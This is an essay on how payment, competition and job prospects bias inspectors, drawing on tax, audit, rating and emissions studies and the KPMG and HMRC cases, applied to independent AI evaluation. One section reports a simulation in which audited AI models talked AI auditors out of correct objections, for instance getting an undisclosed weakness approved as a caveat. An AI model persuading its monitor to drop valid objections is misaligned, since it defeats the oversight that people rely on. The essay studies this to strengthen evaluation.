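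Now the government offers the collector a bonus of 30% of whatever tax he records. By cheating, he gives up 30, so the shared gain shrinks to 20 and the bribe rises to 70. The government still receives nothing. But suppose that another collector is more scrupulous and cheating costs him 60. Without a bonus, he also takes a bribe of 70. With one, cheating costs the pair 110 and saves only 100, so the deal collapses and the owner pays the full tax. In general, a deal survives only while

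*r* + *a* + *c* < 1,

where *r* is the bonus per rupee of tax, and *a* and *c* are the owner's and collector's costs per rupee evaded. The bonus strengthens the collector's bargaining position in every deal, but it brings in tax only from the deals that it breaks.

The survey evidence fits this account. Most owners in the bonus areas paid no more tax, but they estimated the usual yearly bribe for a property like theirs at 594 rupees more than owners elsewhere did, about a third more, and they thought people paid bribes more often. Nearly all the new revenue came from a small number of properties. Teams with a bonus added or revalued about 83 more properties each than other teams, an increase of 86%. The owners of these properties paid much more tax and did not report the rise in bribes.

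The collectors probably knew about many of these properties already. More than half of the "new" ones were built before the trial began in 2011, and the inspectors did not report working longer hours and spent less time in the field. The bonus seems to have led collectors to disclose information they had been keeping to themselves. An AI evaluator that has noticed a fault and left it out of the report is in a similar position, but one that has not looked hard enough needs time and access more than a reward.

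The evidence on bribes is weaker than the evidence on revenue. Tax receipts came from official records, which the researchers checked against bank records. The bribe figures are owners' guesses about similar properties, because few people in a pilot survey would answer a direct question about their own bribes. The estimated increase of 594 rupees is also imprecise. But harder work by collectors could explain only the extra revenue, not the higher bribes that owners in the bonus areas reported.

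Extortion was less of a problem than theory might suggest. Assessments were about 19% too low for typical properties and about right on average for revalued ones, so collectors were not generally inflating bills to threaten people. Taxpayers' satisfaction barely changed on average, though it fell somewhat under the flexible bonus, which also raised the least money. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that clear formulas work better than subjective ratings where staff may not trust their superiors to judge fairly. That is discouraging for AI evaluation, where the quality of a report is often a matter of judgement that no formula can measure.

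Some collectors in the trial justified low collections by telling the researchers that influential taxpayers could have them transferred, which is a closer parallel to informal pressure. In areas without bonuses, owners with a close relative or friend in politics were slightly less likely to have their property revalued. This advantage disappeared where collectors earned bonuses. The researchers warn that this result could be due to chance because it is one of many they examined. If it is real, a large enough reward can outweigh the fear of offending powerful people.

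Transfers were also the department's main way of disciplining staff, though politics often decided them. In a later trial, *Making Moves Matter*, Khan and colleagues used postings as rewards. A good posting resembles access to a new AI model in that people in the field want it and it need not appear in any contract as a payment. But the tax department, which wanted to collect more tax, assigned the postings, whereas the developer usually grants access to a model.

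Punjab's design also depended on an outcome that was easy to count. A rupee of tax is worth the same whichever property it comes from, but paying AI evaluators a bonus per fault would reward them as much for finding a chatbot's rude answer as for finding its help with a weapon, unless someone set different bonuses for different faults. Each tax unit in the trial had thousands of taxpayers, so no single owner could end a collector's career by refusing to deal with him, although an influential owner might try to have him transferred.

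### What a certain audit deters

An experiment in Indonesia changed the chance of inspection but not the inspectors' pay. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages that were about to build a gravel road with a government grant, typically worth about $8,800. A village normally had a 4% chance of a visit from the government's audit agency. Olken randomly chose 283 villages and told them, before they bought any materials, that an audit was certain. The auditors would also read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

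To measure theft without relying on those auditors, Olken sent engineers to dig ten holes in each finished road and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. Some material always blows away or sinks during construction, so the team also built four short roads with measured quantities to learn how much loss was normal. After allowing for that loss, Olken counted as "missing" any money a village claimed to have spent beyond what its road should have cost.

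Missing money fell from 27.7% of spending on the main road in villages with the usual chance of an audit to 19.2% in villages certain to be audited. When Olken compared only villages within the same district and programme year, the reduction for the road alone was 4.8 percentage points and could have been due to chance. But the reduction stayed at about nine points in every version of the analysis that included smaller works such as drains and retaining walls.

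The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the auditors' visit. The agency audited some villages halfway through construction and the others only after Olken's engineers had finished, and missing money fell by similar amounts in both groups. This is encouraging because, as J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* notes, people often considered the audit agency itself corrupt. Villages that the auditors rated higher for paperwork still had less missing money, although the ratings for the physical quality of the road did not predict it.

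Even when villages were certain to be audited, about a fifth of the money was unaccounted for. Auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were usually procedural, such as a missing receipt or a purchase without written bids, and few would have supported a prosecution. Audits appeared to work best where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose from an embarrassing public meeting.

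Officials may also have changed how they took advantage of the project. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of the project head became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of village officials 8 points more likely. The auditors did not check who got jobs. Olken could not rule out that officials hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard, but there are signs of favouritism. Workers with many other social ties should also have been easy to trust, yet they did not become clearly more likely to get paid work. A developer that knows exactly which risks an evaluator will examine could similarly fix problems in those areas and neglect the rest.

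Olken also tried to get villagers to monitor the project themselves. Hundreds of invitations raised attendance by about 40% at the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but had little effect on total missing money. They did reduce the theft of wages, probably because workers came to defend their own pay. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, which prevented village leaders from steering the forms to their supporters. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, later built on the experiment and found that these efforts substantially reduced missing money, but only where no audit was planned. People may put less effort into watching officials when they think a government agency is doing it for them.

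The experiment shows how inspection affects the people inspected, but it provides much less evidence about pressure on the inspector. The auditors worked for the state, and the villages neither paid them nor could deny them future work after an embarrassing audit. Olken could also dig up the road to check the work. The closest equivalent for AI might be to train models with known faults and see whether evaluators find and report them, much as the four test roads gave the engineers a known answer.

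### Bias without a bargain

In the bargain that Khan and colleagues describe, both sides know the honest answer and choose another. An auditor may instead come to believe the convenient answer. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found in laboratory work that a partisan role biases auditors' private judgement. Earlier work by Bazerman and other co-authors, which Duflo and colleagues cite, suggested that auditors are psychologically unable to remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

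If that is right, neither penalties for lying nor rewards for candour will do much to change the report of an auditor who sincerely believes a lenient conclusion. She could also sign a truthful statement that nobody had influenced her findings. METR's assurances about OpenAI's review cannot cover this kind of bias either, because no evaluator can rule out a bias it cannot detect in itself.

Duflo and colleagues saw their trial partly as a test of whether such ties could withstand better incentives. The ties did not, or at least not fully, because the same audit firms reported more honestly at plants that had not chosen them. But this was a fairly easy case for incentives to correct, because a Gujarat auditor who wrote down a dust reading without taking a sample knew the number was invented. An AI evaluator deciding whether a 3% failure rate is "manageable" is making a judgment, which leaves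 more room for sincere bias. Paying evaluators for accuracy would also be harder, because no back-check can establish whether "manageable" is the correct description.

Laboratory experiments are well suited to isolating this effect because the researcher can hold the evidence constant and change only the role. A difference in judgement then cannot come from a bribe or from seeing different facts. The experiments are much less useful for estimating how large the bias is among working evaluators. Review of drafts by colleagues might reduce it, and years of cooperation with one developer might make it worse, but a short laboratory task includes neither.

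The same approach would be inexpensive to try on AI evaluations. For example, Harrow could give two groups of analysts the same 50 transcripts of Calder's model misbehaving, telling one group that Calder had commissioned the review and the other that an insurer had. If the first group consistently rated the behaviour as less serious, Harrow would have evidence of bias, even if every analyst was honest and Calder had never contacted any of them.

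### Auditors that are AI models

Developers increasingly use AI models to check the work of other AI models. These auditors have no careers or unpaid bills that could expose them to informal pressure, but the model under audit might still be able to persuade them. The Strange Loop Canon blog post *Who Audits the Auditors?* reports a small simulation that tested this.

The simulation used 150 invented cases about purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and what to disclose about a model before release. In each case, one AI model defended a decision that the evidence only partly supported. A second model, acting as auditor, gave a private first verdict. In most versions, the first model could reply before the auditor gave a final verdict. The measure of failure was how often the auditor first objected, then approved the decision, with or without caveats, despite receiving no new evidence.

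This happened in 12% of cases. In one, a model had met its overall target for release but performed poorly for small-business customers. The auditor correctly objected that the rules required either disclosure or an approved fix. The audited model conceded that its evidence was incomplete, but argued that disclosing the weakness and testing it later would be reasonable. The auditor then approved the release, treating the unmet requirement as a caveat. This looked careful but had the same effect as dropping the objection.

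A reminder to stay independent and not to mistake confidence or a polished explanation for evidence reduced the failure rate to 4%. The remaining failures all occurred in the cases about disclosure, especially when the audited model could read the auditor's full reasoning and address its exact doubts. Human evaluators face a similar situation when a developer comments on a draft report.

These results are exploratory. They come from one author's blog post, which does not give the number of cases behind each percentage. When the audited model could not reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases, but even an auditor that wrongly approved 11% of such cases in the long run would approve none in a sample of 25 about one time in twenty. The simulation also had no fees, future invitations or other inducements, so it tests only persuasion, not the pressure a developer can put on an evaluator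 that depends on it.

Strange Loop Canon suggests that an auditor should drop an objection only after receiving evidence that answers it or explaining why it no longer matters. The post says this rule may be too strict, because a good argument about existing evidence can be a legitimate reason to change one's mind. The simulation cannot show how strict the rule should be, because the auditor's objection was correct in every case by design, and an auditor that ignored all replies would have scored perfectly. Real developers sometimes point out genuine mistakes, so a better test would include cases in which the auditor's first verdict was wrong.

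## Statistical studies of inspectors chosen or later hired by those they inspect

Experiments on inspectors are rare because few governments let researchers decide who inspects whom. Economists have more often studied existing inspection markets, using records of car tests, bond ratings and factory audits. These records show how inspectors behave when their income has been at stake for years. But because the researchers did not assign the inspectors, they have to rule out other reasons why some inspectors look lenient.

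### Emissions tests

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Since garages can't compete on price, they can instead attract drivers by passing their cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to come back the next year. Losing a customer could cost a garage far more than the test fee, since servicing and repairs for a single car can be worth over $2,000 a year.

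The researchers compared stations with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. They controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for area and year. Each extra rival was associated with a rise of 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate. Because only 7% of cars fail, this small rise means that about one failure in 80 became a pass. The estimate implies that, over the four years, at least 39,000 passes would have been failures if no station had had a rival nearby.

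The effect varied with the car and the station, as these figures from their regressions show:

| Tests | Change in pass rate for each extra station nearby (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Cars from model years 1996–2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from model year 2001 or later | About 0 |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | −0.06, not clearly different from zero |
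| Stations that test only their owner's fleet | −0.82 |

The difference between older and newer cars is the best evidence of cheating. A mechanic can erase the faults stored in a car's computer, but this also resets the computer's self-checks, which then take many miles of driving to complete. Cars from 2000 or earlier may take the test with two self-checks incomplete, but newer cars may have only one. Erasing faults is therefore much more likely to work on the older cars, and only the older cars passed more often where garages had more rivals. Cleaner cars or richer neighbourhoods would not easily explain why the pattern changes at exactly that model year.

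The fleet stations are a weaker comparison. They belong to organisations such as city governments and utilities and are closed to the public, so they have no customers to lose. They passed clearly fewer cars where there were more stations nearby, which counts against the explanation that cars in those areas were simply cleaner. But a perfect comparison group would have shown no effect, so areas with many stations must differ from areas with few in some way that the study did not capture. Bennett and colleagues accept that their results do not definitively prove cause, since garages choose where to open.

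New stations were about one percentage point stricter than established ones where they had no rivals, and were more lenient only where they had four or five rivals nearby. Four in ten new stations closed within a year, so they had good reason to please their customers. A new AI evaluator looking for its first contracts may be in a similar position.

Hardly any of this leniency seems to have involved bribes to inspectors. Garages paid their inspectors by the hour, undercover operations seldom found such bribes, and inspectors who changed jobs adopted the pass rate of their new garage. The garages themselves were lenient because they wanted future business, which makes this a good example of informal pressure.

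The study measures only the extra leniency that comes with a nearby rival. A garage with no rival within two blocks still has customers who could drive further, so it also has a reason to be lenient. According to earlier research that Bennett and colleagues cite, between 20% and 50% of the cars that should fail such tests pass fraudulently. The New York effect looks much smaller than the one in Gujarat partly because the back-checks in Gujarat measured the whole gap between the auditors' reports and the truth.

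Drivers in Mexico City bribed technicians to pass their cars' emissions tests. The test centres' computers did not let technicians type in a reading, so a technician who took a bribe would test a clean "donor" car again and record the result under the dirty car's number plate. This leaves runs of suspiciously similar readings from cars that have little in common, and Oliva (2015), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, developed a statistical test to detect it. In a 2012 draft of the study, Oliva reported evidence of the practice at 63 of the 80 centres in 2003.

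Oliva estimated how many drivers cheated by using the centres with the least sign of cheating to predict how often each car should pass, then attributing the extra passes at other centres to bribes. By this estimate, at least 9.6% of owners of older cars paid a bribe, typically about $20, when an honest test cost $16. Nobody observed these bribes, so the percentage depends on the model. But the estimated price is plausible, because newspaper reporters took a polluting car to seven centres in 2002 and got it passed at six of them by paying an extra $5 to $40.

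### Choosing a lenient inspector

Oliva thought the 9.6% was probably too low because drivers who meant to cheat may have gone to centres they knew would accept a bribe. The more honest centres would then have tested unusually clean cars, so their pass rate would have been a poor guide to what the pass rate at the other centres should have been. More generally, customers who choose lenient inspectors can produce the same statistics as inspectors who become lenient.

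Suppose a town has two garages, each testing 500 similar cars. One passes 90% of them and the other passes 98%, so the town's pass rate is 94%. Drivers tell each other about the difference, and 300 of them switch to the easier garage. It now tests 800 cars and the strict one tests 200, which raises the town's pass rate to 96.4%. A researcher who compared this town with one that had a single garage might conclude that competition had corrupted the mechanics, even though neither garage had changed its behaviour.

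Strict garages may also go out of business. A fifth of New York's stations closed during the four years of the study. Among stations that never had a rival nearby, 10.9% ranked in the strictest tenth statewide, compared with 9.1% of the others. This difference could arise because some garages relaxed their standards to compete, or because the strictest lost customers and closed.

The air is equally dirty whether an inspector bends the rules to keep a client or has always been lenient and sincerely believes the verdicts, but the remedies differ. Penalties and back-checks can stop the first kind of inspector but do much less about the second. If Calder, the invented developer, hires Harrow because Harrow's staff worry less than other evaluators about computer attacks, Harrow's report may be honest and still give the public a rosier picture than most experts would. The remedy then is to stop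 Calder from choosing its evaluator, as the Gujarat reform stopped plants from choosing their auditors.

A researcher can partly separate the two explanations by comparing two inspectors' verdicts on the same thing, or one inspector's verdicts on different clients. Several studies of bond ratings make one of these comparisons.

### Who pays for a bond rating

A credit rating is a grade, from AAA down to D, for how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors originally paid for these grades. The agency Moody's began charging borrowers instead in 1970, and its competitor Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the gap between these dates to study corporate bonds that both agencies had rated.

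When only Moody's charged borrowers for ratings, it rated the same bond higher on average than S&P did. After S&P also began charging them, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. According to a 2011 summary of the research, the rise was about 20% of a rating category. That saved a typical borrower roughly 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose borrowers had more to gain from a better rating.

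Borrowers' shopping for a lenient agency does not easily explain this result, because the study follows both agencies' ratings of the same bonds. The result also agrees with the Gujarat trial, where the same audit firms reported more honestly when the plant was not paying them. However, the study covers only one switch by one agency, and other events in 1974 could have affected the two agencies differently. It also can't show which standard was right. S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid, since an investor who hopes to buy a bond cheaply might prefer a low rating. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that participants' ratings leaned towards what their investor clients wanted, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. An AI evaluator paid by an insurer or a rival developer could have a similar bias.

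*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) tests whether S&P and Moody's became more generous in the industries where a third agency, Fitch, had gained the most market share. In the typical industry, Fitch issued less than a tenth of bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its share grew much faster in some industries than in others.

When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, a typical difference between industries and years, companies' ratings were 0.19 steps higher on average. That is equivalent to moving one company in five up a step, for example from A− to A. The estimate fell to one company in nine, and was less certain, when each company was compared only with itself over time. For individual bonds, it was only one bond in 17.

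The ratings were also less useful for predicting default in industries where Fitch's share was high. Companies there with a poor ("speculative") rating were only 2.2 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a good one, compared with 7.7 times where Fitch's share was low. This counts against the idea that borrowers in those industries had simply become safer, because that alone should not have made ratings a worse guide to which companies were weak.

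Borrowers cannot easily hide a bad rating in this market. S&P and Moody's rate almost every corporate bond sold to the US public, whether or not the borrower pays, so a company that also hires Fitch still receives ratings from both. Chatbot Arena, by contrast, let developers discard the scores they disliked. Becker and Milbourn therefore suspect that competition reduced the value of a good reputation, because an agency that expects to lose business to a rival anyway has less future income to protect by being accurate. Paying inspectors well is meant to do the opposite, by giving them more to lose from dismissal.

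Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this result. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, they re-examined the same market and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn themselves mention a study of insurance companies' ratings in which a second agency's entry made ratings more informative. The evidence that ratings are higher when borrowers pay for them is therefore stronger than the evidence that more agencies make ratings worse. It would be a mistake to assume that having more AI evaluators will raise standards, or that it will lead evaluators to compete by lowering them.

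Secrecy may also matter. Columbia Business School describes research that found private credit ratings are more inflated and less accurate than public ones, and that they hide some of the risk in insurers' portfolios. The comparison does not isolate the effect of secrecy, because companies that seek private ratings may differ from other companies. But it fits the theory that an inspector risks less by being lenient when few people can compare the verdict with what happens later.

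### Auditors who know the factory

Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire auditors to check their suppliers' factories for child labour, unpaid wages, blocked fire exits and similar problems. These audits may resemble AI evaluation more closely than car tests do. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares the difficulty of auditing a large technology platform's automated decisions with that of auditing human rights in a large supply chain.

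*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one auditing company between 2004 and 2009. It compared each factory with itself over time, so that factories that were always bad could not distort the results. It also accounted for how many times each factory had already been audited, since problems may decline after repeated inspections.

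Auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory or its agents paid for the audit than when the brand did. The brands nearly always decided who paid, and interviews suggested that they did not base the decision on a factory's record or attitude. This makes it less likely that the difference arose because cleaner factories were the ones that paid. The result agrees with the Gujarat trial and the bond ratings, in a market where the client usually had not asked for the inspection.

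Teams also recorded fewer violations if one of their members had audited the factory before, and more if the team had longer experience at the auditing company or more training. In a check limited to teams whose members were all 30 or younger, the first year of experience was associated with about 6% more recorded violations, and each further year with a slightly smaller increase. Auditors therefore seem to have become stricter with experience in the job but more lenient towards factories they already knew.

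Short and colleagues suggest two reasons for the effect of familiarity. A returning auditor may have become friendly with the managers, or may look again at whatever seemed important last time and miss something new. A rule against gifts might help with the friendship, but it wouldn't change what the auditor looks at. Sending a different but equally experienced auditor could help with both. This is easy for a company with hundreds of auditors, but harder in AI, where experienced evaluators have often gained their experience by testing the same few developers' models.

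Requiring auditors to rotate between clients is unlikely to be enough, since Gujarat's ordinary auditors misreported even though they could not serve the same plant for more than three years. An auditor who must leave one client still needs a reputation that attracts other clients.

All-male teams also recorded fewer violations than teams with women. Most workers in these factories were women and most managers were men, and auditors said that female workers talked more openly to female auditors, which may explain the difference. But the auditing company did not assign teams at random and may have sent different teams to different kinds of visit. In an AI company, the choice of evaluators could similarly affect what they find if junior staff were more willing to confide in some evaluators than in others.

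The study's main weakness is that it counts only recorded violations, and nobody checked whether teams that recorded few had missed any. The count also gives a poorly stocked first-aid box as much weight as a locked fire exit. A seasoned auditor who ignores trivial faults to concentrate on serious ones could look lenient in these data while doing a better job.

### Jobs with the companies they rate

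Analysts at rating agencies often leave for better-paid jobs at the companies they rated, much as staff move between AI evaluators and developers. *The Job Rating Game* (2019) quotes former US Representative Barney Frank, who thought it contrary to human nature for an analyst to criticise a firm and then hope for a job there.

*Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found evidence that credit analysts inflated their ratings of companies that later hired them. It compared the analysts' ratings before the move with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. The analysts' ratings of their future employers also became less informative about the companies' credit as measured by market prices. The analysts did not inflate their ratings of other companies, so they had not become more lenient in general.

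That detail rules out the most obvious form of selection. If companies simply preferred to hire lenient analysts, those analysts should have been lenient with every company they rated. Another possibility is that an analyst joins a company because she sincerely admires it, and rates it highly for the same reason. The ratings were less informative, which suggests that, if so, her admiration was affecting her judgement. The study can't detect analysts who flattered a company but were never hired by it.

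Kempf (2020), in *The job rating game*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Kempf linked analysts' careers to their ratings of securities backed by pools of loans, such as mortgages. The investment banks that arranged these securities were more likely to hire the accurate analysts. Analysts' accuracy also improved when their chance of being hired by a bank rose, and Kempf traced such rises to two separate sources.

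Both findings can be true, partly because the employers wanted different things. A company that issues bonds benefits from a better rating of its own debt, so it may reward an analyst who provides one. An investment bank needs someone who understands risk to analyse or design securities, and an analyst's past ratings are a public record of that skill. A bank may want favours as well, but in Kempf's data analysts' incentive to look competent seems to have been stronger on average.

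An average can also hide a few favours. Suppose an analyst rates 20 companies and is wrong by one step on average. Hoping for a new job, she works harder and cuts her error to 0.8 steps for 19 of them, but rates the company she wants to join two steps too high. Her average error falls from 1 to 0.86. A study of her whole record would find that the job market had made her more accurate. To detect the favour, a study would have to look separately at her rating of her future employer.

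An AI evaluator's staff probably have an incentive to be accurate, which demonstrates their skill, and an incentive to be lenient, which may please a future employer. Developers need people who can find faults in models, and a tester who discovers a serious one has shown that ability. But the likely employer is also the company under evaluation, as in the study by Cornaggia and colleagues, and much of the tester's work may be confidential. If outsiders cannot see who found what, accurate work does less to build a tester's reputation with other employers, while the developer still knows who was helpful.

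A ban on inspectors joining the companies they inspect would remove both the temptation to be lenient and the reward for skill. In US accounting, auditors must wait a year before joining a company they audited. J. Edward Ketz, quoted in the Project On Government Oversight's *Accounting's Big Lie*, considers a year too short and believes that companies hire only the auditors who "played ball". Kempf's results suggest that his belief is too sweeping, at least for credit analysts.

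### Inspecting the auditors

American companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the reforms that followed the collapse of the energy company Enron did not change this. Instead, a 2002 law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to regulate the auditors of companies that sell shares to the public. The board's inspectors examine a selection of each accounting firm's audits.

In 2010, according to Bennett and colleagues, New York also carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of the garages that test its cars. These audits and customer complaints led the state to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109, affecting fewer than one station in fifty.

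Garages with more rivals nearby still passed more of the older cars, so this amount of oversight did not remove the pressure to please customers. It may have reduced that pressure, but the study cannot show by how much, because the same department supervised every station. The Gujarat trial cannot isolate the effect of oversight either, because it combined surprise checks with other reforms.

Such oversight works best if a firm cannot predict which audits the inspectors will examine. Staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential information about which audits the regulator planned to inspect.

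## Case records from tax authorities, regulators and certifiers

### The leaked inspection lists at KPMG

Statistics can suggest that inspectors favour companies that might hire them, but they seldom show who asked for what. In the KPMG case, investigators had emails and testimony. *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sets out the sequence of events, and KPMG admitted the facts in it.

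The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) keeps secret which audits it will inspect until it notifies the firm. In its 2013 inspections of KPMG, it found faults in 23 of 50 audits, or 46%, up from 34% the year before. KPMG made better inspection results a priority and hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB team that inspected it. Before he left the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied confidential files, including the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year.

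Sweet's new colleagues at KPMG questioned him over lunch on his first day. He testified that David Middendorf, the partner in charge of audit quality, asked whether the PCAOB would inspect a particular bank's audit, and told him the next day to remember where his paycheck came from. About a week later, Sweet handed over the list. It was of limited use in 2015, because KPMG had already locked the files of all but two of the audits. The firm used it mainly to prepare its partners for the inspectors' questions.

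Sweet's friend Cynthia Holder still worked at the PCAOB and hoped to follow him to KPMG. On 11 May 2015 he told her that he would deliver her résumé to his boss by hand. On 12 May he asked her for a confidential document, and she sent it the same day. In June she told him that the PCAOB had cancelled one of its inspections. KPMG offered her a job in July. In a separate order, the SEC noted that she leaked the information while she was seeking work at the firm. Neither order describes an explicit exchange of documents for a job, but her hope of being hired gave her an obvious reason to help.

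The leak did the most damage in 2016. Jeffrey Wada, another PCAOB inspector, was angry that the board had not promoted him. He phoned Holder, who by then worked at KPMG, and read her the names of 13 clients whose audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG had already issued its opinions on these companies, but professional standards allowed 45 days to assemble the audit files, so it still had time to edit them. Staff reviewed and revised the files for seven banks. To hide the reason, a partner told the teams that the reviews were routine and covered all 35 banks in a monitoring programme.

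That year the PCAOB did not criticize how KPMG had checked banks' general allowances for bad loans, which had been a weak point for years. It even singled out two of the revised audits as unusually good. After the leak came to light, the PCAOB inspected the audits of ten other banks and found faults in this area in six. The comparison is inexact because the banks were different, but it suggests that the earlier results had hidden a continuing problem.

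In January 2017 Wada gave Holder a preliminary list for the next round of inspections. According to the Justice Department's *Former PCAOB Employee Sentenced*, he also gave her his résumé and asked for help getting a job at KPMG. The scheme ended after Sweet warned one partner about a coming inspection. The partner suspected that the firm had inside information, and her concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB.

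The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) reports that the penalty also covered widespread cheating on KPMG's internal training exams. In the criminal cases, four people pleaded guilty, and Middendorf and Wada were found guilty at trial. But in 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in an unrelated case that a regulator's confidential plans were not "property" under the wire fraud law. The law firm King & Spalding explains that the government then conceded that its evidence against Middendorf and Wada was insufficient. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that a judge also threw out the convictions of the four who had pleaded guilty. Holder had already served eight months in prison. These reversals concerned what counts as fraud, and KPMG's admissions still stand.

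KPMG now locks its electronic files within two business days of issuing an opinion. The PCAOB barred its senior staff for one year from seeking work at the firms they inspect, but Haggerty (2018), in *PCAOB imposes one-year revolving door ban after alleged KPMG leak*, reported that a new chairman was already reviewing the ban. The ban might have discouraged Holder, but Wada's first leak followed a missed promotion rather than a job application. It also didn't restrict people moving from the firms to the PCAOB. The Project On Government Oversight's *How Accountants Took Washington’s Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme* used LinkedIn profiles to estimate that more than 40% of PCAOB employees in 2019 had worked for one of the four largest accounting firms.

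The PCAOB itself has since come under pressure. Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* (2026) reports that the SEC removed four of the board's five members and cut board pay sharply. Meanwhile, the inspection results of the four largest firms have improved astonishingly, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). The improvement could reflect better audits or a softer regulator, but the post cautions that any explanation is speculative because the PCAOB's internal work is secret.

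### HMRC and Goldman Sachs

KPMG's partners knew they should not have the lists. It is much harder to say whether anyone did wrong in the best-known British case, a 2010 tax settlement between Goldman Sachs and HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority.

Goldman had rewarded some employees with share options under a scheme designed to avoid National Insurance contributions, a tax on wages. More than 20 other companies had used the same scheme. In 2005 they agreed to pay the contributions in full, and HMRC charged them no interest. Goldman refused these terms and was still fighting the claim five years later.

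According to the High Court's judgment in *UK Uncut Legal Action Ltd v HM Revenue and Customs & Anor* (2013), Dave Hartnett, HMRC's most senior tax official, and several colleagues met Goldman's representatives on 19 November 2010 and settled six disputes at once. Goldman agreed to pay the contributions in full and conceded two technical disputes. HMRC conceded another, dropped an inquiry into the bank's employment arrangements and gave up the interest on the contributions.

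HMRC later admitted several mistakes. Hartnett wrongly thought there was a legal obstacle to charging interest, and he had not asked the lawyers handling the case. The officials at the meeting overlooked that a settlement of this size needed the approval of an internal board, so Goldman left believing the deal was final. HMRC does not seem to have kept a note of what the two sides agreed.

On 30 November the board approved the settlement except for the waived interest, which it thought Goldman should pay from 2005 onwards. The same day the Chancellor, George Osborne, announced that the 15 leading banks, including Goldman, had signed a voluntary code on paying tax. Goldman was furious about the board's decision and threatened to leave the code. On 7 December Hartnett wrote to a colleague who had also been at the meeting that the risks included "major embarrassment" to the Chancellor, HMRC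 and the two of them. HMRC's lawyers met the next day and struggled to justify a settlement without interest, although their head advised Hartnett that HMRC could legally choose whether to ask for it. On 9 December Hartnett, who had helped to negotiate the settlement, and another commissioner, Melanie Dawes, overruled the board and confirmed the original deal.

The public learned about this only because a lawyer at HMRC disclosed it in 2011. HMRC refused to discuss Goldman's affairs at hearings of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, citing confidentiality. According to Tax Journal's *Hartnett denies misleading MPs and says sorry*, Hartnett apologised for the mistake over interest. In UK Parliament's *MPs publish report on handling of tax disputes* (2011), the committee said HMRC's relationship with large companies appeared "far too cosy". The government's chief auditor had put the lost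 interest at up to £8 million, and a whistleblower at up to £20 million. The committee was also concerned that whistleblowers faced threats of dismissal.

The next reviewer, Sir Andrew Park, a retired High Court judge who specialised in tax, could read the confidential papers. He examined five settlements, worth £3.6 billion in total, for the National Audit Office's *Settling large tax disputes* (2012). The report named none of the companies, but HMRC's barrister later confirmed that "Company E" was Goldman. Park found all five settlements reasonable. He would not have defended not charging Goldman interest if that had been the only issue, because Goldman would have gained by holding out longer than everyone else. But he thought the concession might have persuaded Goldman to give way on the other disputes. He also thought the deal was almost certainly binding by the time HMRC's board saw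 it.

Despite Park's finding, the National Audit Office concluded that the whistleblowers' concerns made sense given the part of the settlement they could see. In some of the five cases, HMRC had excluded its own specialists from the final negotiations and had not properly explained the result to them. The auditors found no clear justification for the special approval procedures HMRC had used in the four largest cases.

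In December 2011, before Park began his review, Hartnett told colleagues about a conversation with Amyas Morse, head of the National Audit Office. According to Hartnett, Morse had told his staff he expected that "nothing of substance will be found". UK Uncut Legal Action, a group that campaigns against tax avoidance, later suggested in court that this was a signal to Morse's staff. The judge thought it was more likely a prediction. Even an innocent prediction by the head of an office could influence its staff, but Park was an outsider and said he had received full answers to his questions.

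UK Uncut asked the High Court to declare the settlement unlawful, and in May 2013 Mr Justice Nicol refused. HMRC's published strategy told staff not to agree "package deals", and Hartnett had written in 2007 that there should be no horse-trading between unrelated points. But the strategy defined a package deal as a single payment not divided among the disputes, and Nicol agreed with Park that the settlement had not broken this rule, since the parties had settled each dispute separately. He also held that officials could lawfully consider HMRC's relationship with Goldman and its reputation for keeping promises.

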